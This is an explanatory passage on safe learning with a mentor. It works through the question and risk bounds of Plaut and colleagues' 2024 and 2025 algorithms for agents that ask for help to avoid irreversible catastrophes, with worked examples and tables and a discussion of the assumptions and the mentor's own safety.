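The robot can make mistakes only in the interval where the mentor switches from crossing to the detour. It spends at most T/g rounds there before the first split, at an extra risk of at most L/g each, or LT/g² in total. After each split the remaining interval is half as wide, so the next T/g rounds add at most half as much. The sum is at most 2LT/g². The theorem's bound is this sum times the number of stretches on which the mentor's action stays the same, which is two here. The robot asks at most 5g questions if the slopes range from 0 to 1.

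With L = 1 and at most 5 percentage points more total risk than the mentor, the limits are as follows.

| Rounds | Most questions | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 4,500 | 45% |
| 1 million | about 45,000 | 4.5% |
| 100 million | about 450,000 | 0.45% |

The robot has to ask more questions for the total risk to fall as the number of rounds grows. With a million rounds, reducing the extra risk to 0.4 points raises the limit to about 158,000 questions, or 16% of rounds.

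### When the mentor's policy is too complicated

The robot benefits from its mentor's simple policy, which switches actions only once. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, an agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never does.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each of 10,000 sections of the line. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L/20,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it gets no answer for at least 90% of the sections and can only guess in those. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.0025%. Over a million rounds with random situations, the agent has about a 0.001% chance of surviving.

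For their general algorithm, Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of a class's ability to fit arbitrary patterns of answers. If they use the VC dimension, they also assume that the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The agent assigns a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of this class and lowers the weights of policies that contradict the mentor's answers. It uses these weights to predict the mentor's action, and asks for help when the mentor has not recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation. It also occasionally asks at random so that it can correct its predictions.

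### When mistakes change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes, where the agent must also earn reward. Transitions are random and unknown, some are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. They require that using the answer from a nearby state give nearly the same next-state probabilities as using the answer for the current state. This replaces the earlier requirement that the risks be similar.

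Their regret compares two separate runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor, so it includes everything the agent loses after falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. For states described by n numbers, the agent's regret and the expected number of questions are both at most of the order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

ignoring logarithms and factors for the difficulty of the problem. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average loss and the rate of asking go to zero.

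The algorithm is the same kind as before, and the proof reuses its safety bound. The total extra risk of an irreversible mistake is of the order T^(−1/(2n+2)). With rewards between 0 and 1, such a mistake can reduce later reward by at most about T. Multiplying this loss by the extra risk gives the regret bound.

Earlier regret bounds for agents with a mentor and irreversible transitions, including the bound in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a finite number of states and grew in proportion to that number. They therefore don't apply to a robot whose states never repeat exactly.

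### The cost in questions

The rate of asking falls very slowly when a state has many measurements. The table sets all the omitted factors to 1.

| Measurements per state | Rate of asking over a million steps | Steps before the rate falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

The agent needs an answer near every state it may encounter. If answers are spaced 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten questions, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion. The average loss of reward has the same exponent, so the frequency of questions and the average loss both fall more slowly when the state has more dimensions.

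Even in one dimension, a million steps could require about 32,000 questions, or more than 500 hours of work if each takes the mentor a minute. The number of questions keeps growing even as the agent asks less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when the dimension n is large, and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it has less to ask.

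The 2024 and 2025 algorithms also trade off questions against safety differently. In one dimension and over a million rounds, again with all other factors set to 1, the 2024 bounds give 100,000 questions and an extra total risk of 1%. The 2025 bounds give about 32,000 questions and an extra total risk of 3.2%.

### Do answers carry over to similar states?

An X-ray with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot probably call for the same treatment. But if the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, applying an answer about the smaller spot to the larger one could kill the patient. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reply that a suitable description of the state would place the two spots far apart. This preserves the assumption that nearby states call for similar treatment, but safety then depends on the distance measure. The agent doesn't need the full description, but it must correctly measure the distance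 to the nearest relevant answer. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

If the delivery robot measures only the angle of a slope, an icy slope of 0.3 looks identical to the dry one where the mentor answered "cross". The distance between them is zero, so the robot crosses without asking. More answers from dry days would not help. A random question on an icy day might reveal the problem, but the longer the robot has to operate, the smaller the share of steps on which it asks random questions.

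Some such assumption is necessary. Without one, a single wrong action could guarantee a catastrophe no matter how close the situation was to a familiar one, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent then cannot succeed with a slowly growing number of questions, even if the mentor's policy is easy to learn in the usual sense.

### Is the mentor safe?

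The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't ensure that the agent is safe if the mentor isn't. If the mentor has a 0.01% risk of catastrophe in each round, its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 37%, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, it may be better not to build the application.

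But the mentor does not have to recognise every danger. These agents ask the mentor what to do, whereas SABRE's oracle has to judge actions that the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may miss the danger in a complicated plan even if they would never carry it out themselves. Relying on a mentor's ordinary habits can therefore be safe even when relying on the same person to approve unfamiliar plans would not be.

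The mentor also has to be available, and the agent has to ask, while a crash can still be avoided. The theory assumes that an answer arrives before the agent acts, but for the car 30 metres from the wall, even an immediate answer would come too late.

A safe mentor may still earn little reward. The agent in the 2025 paper learns from the mentor's answers and not from rewards, so it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.
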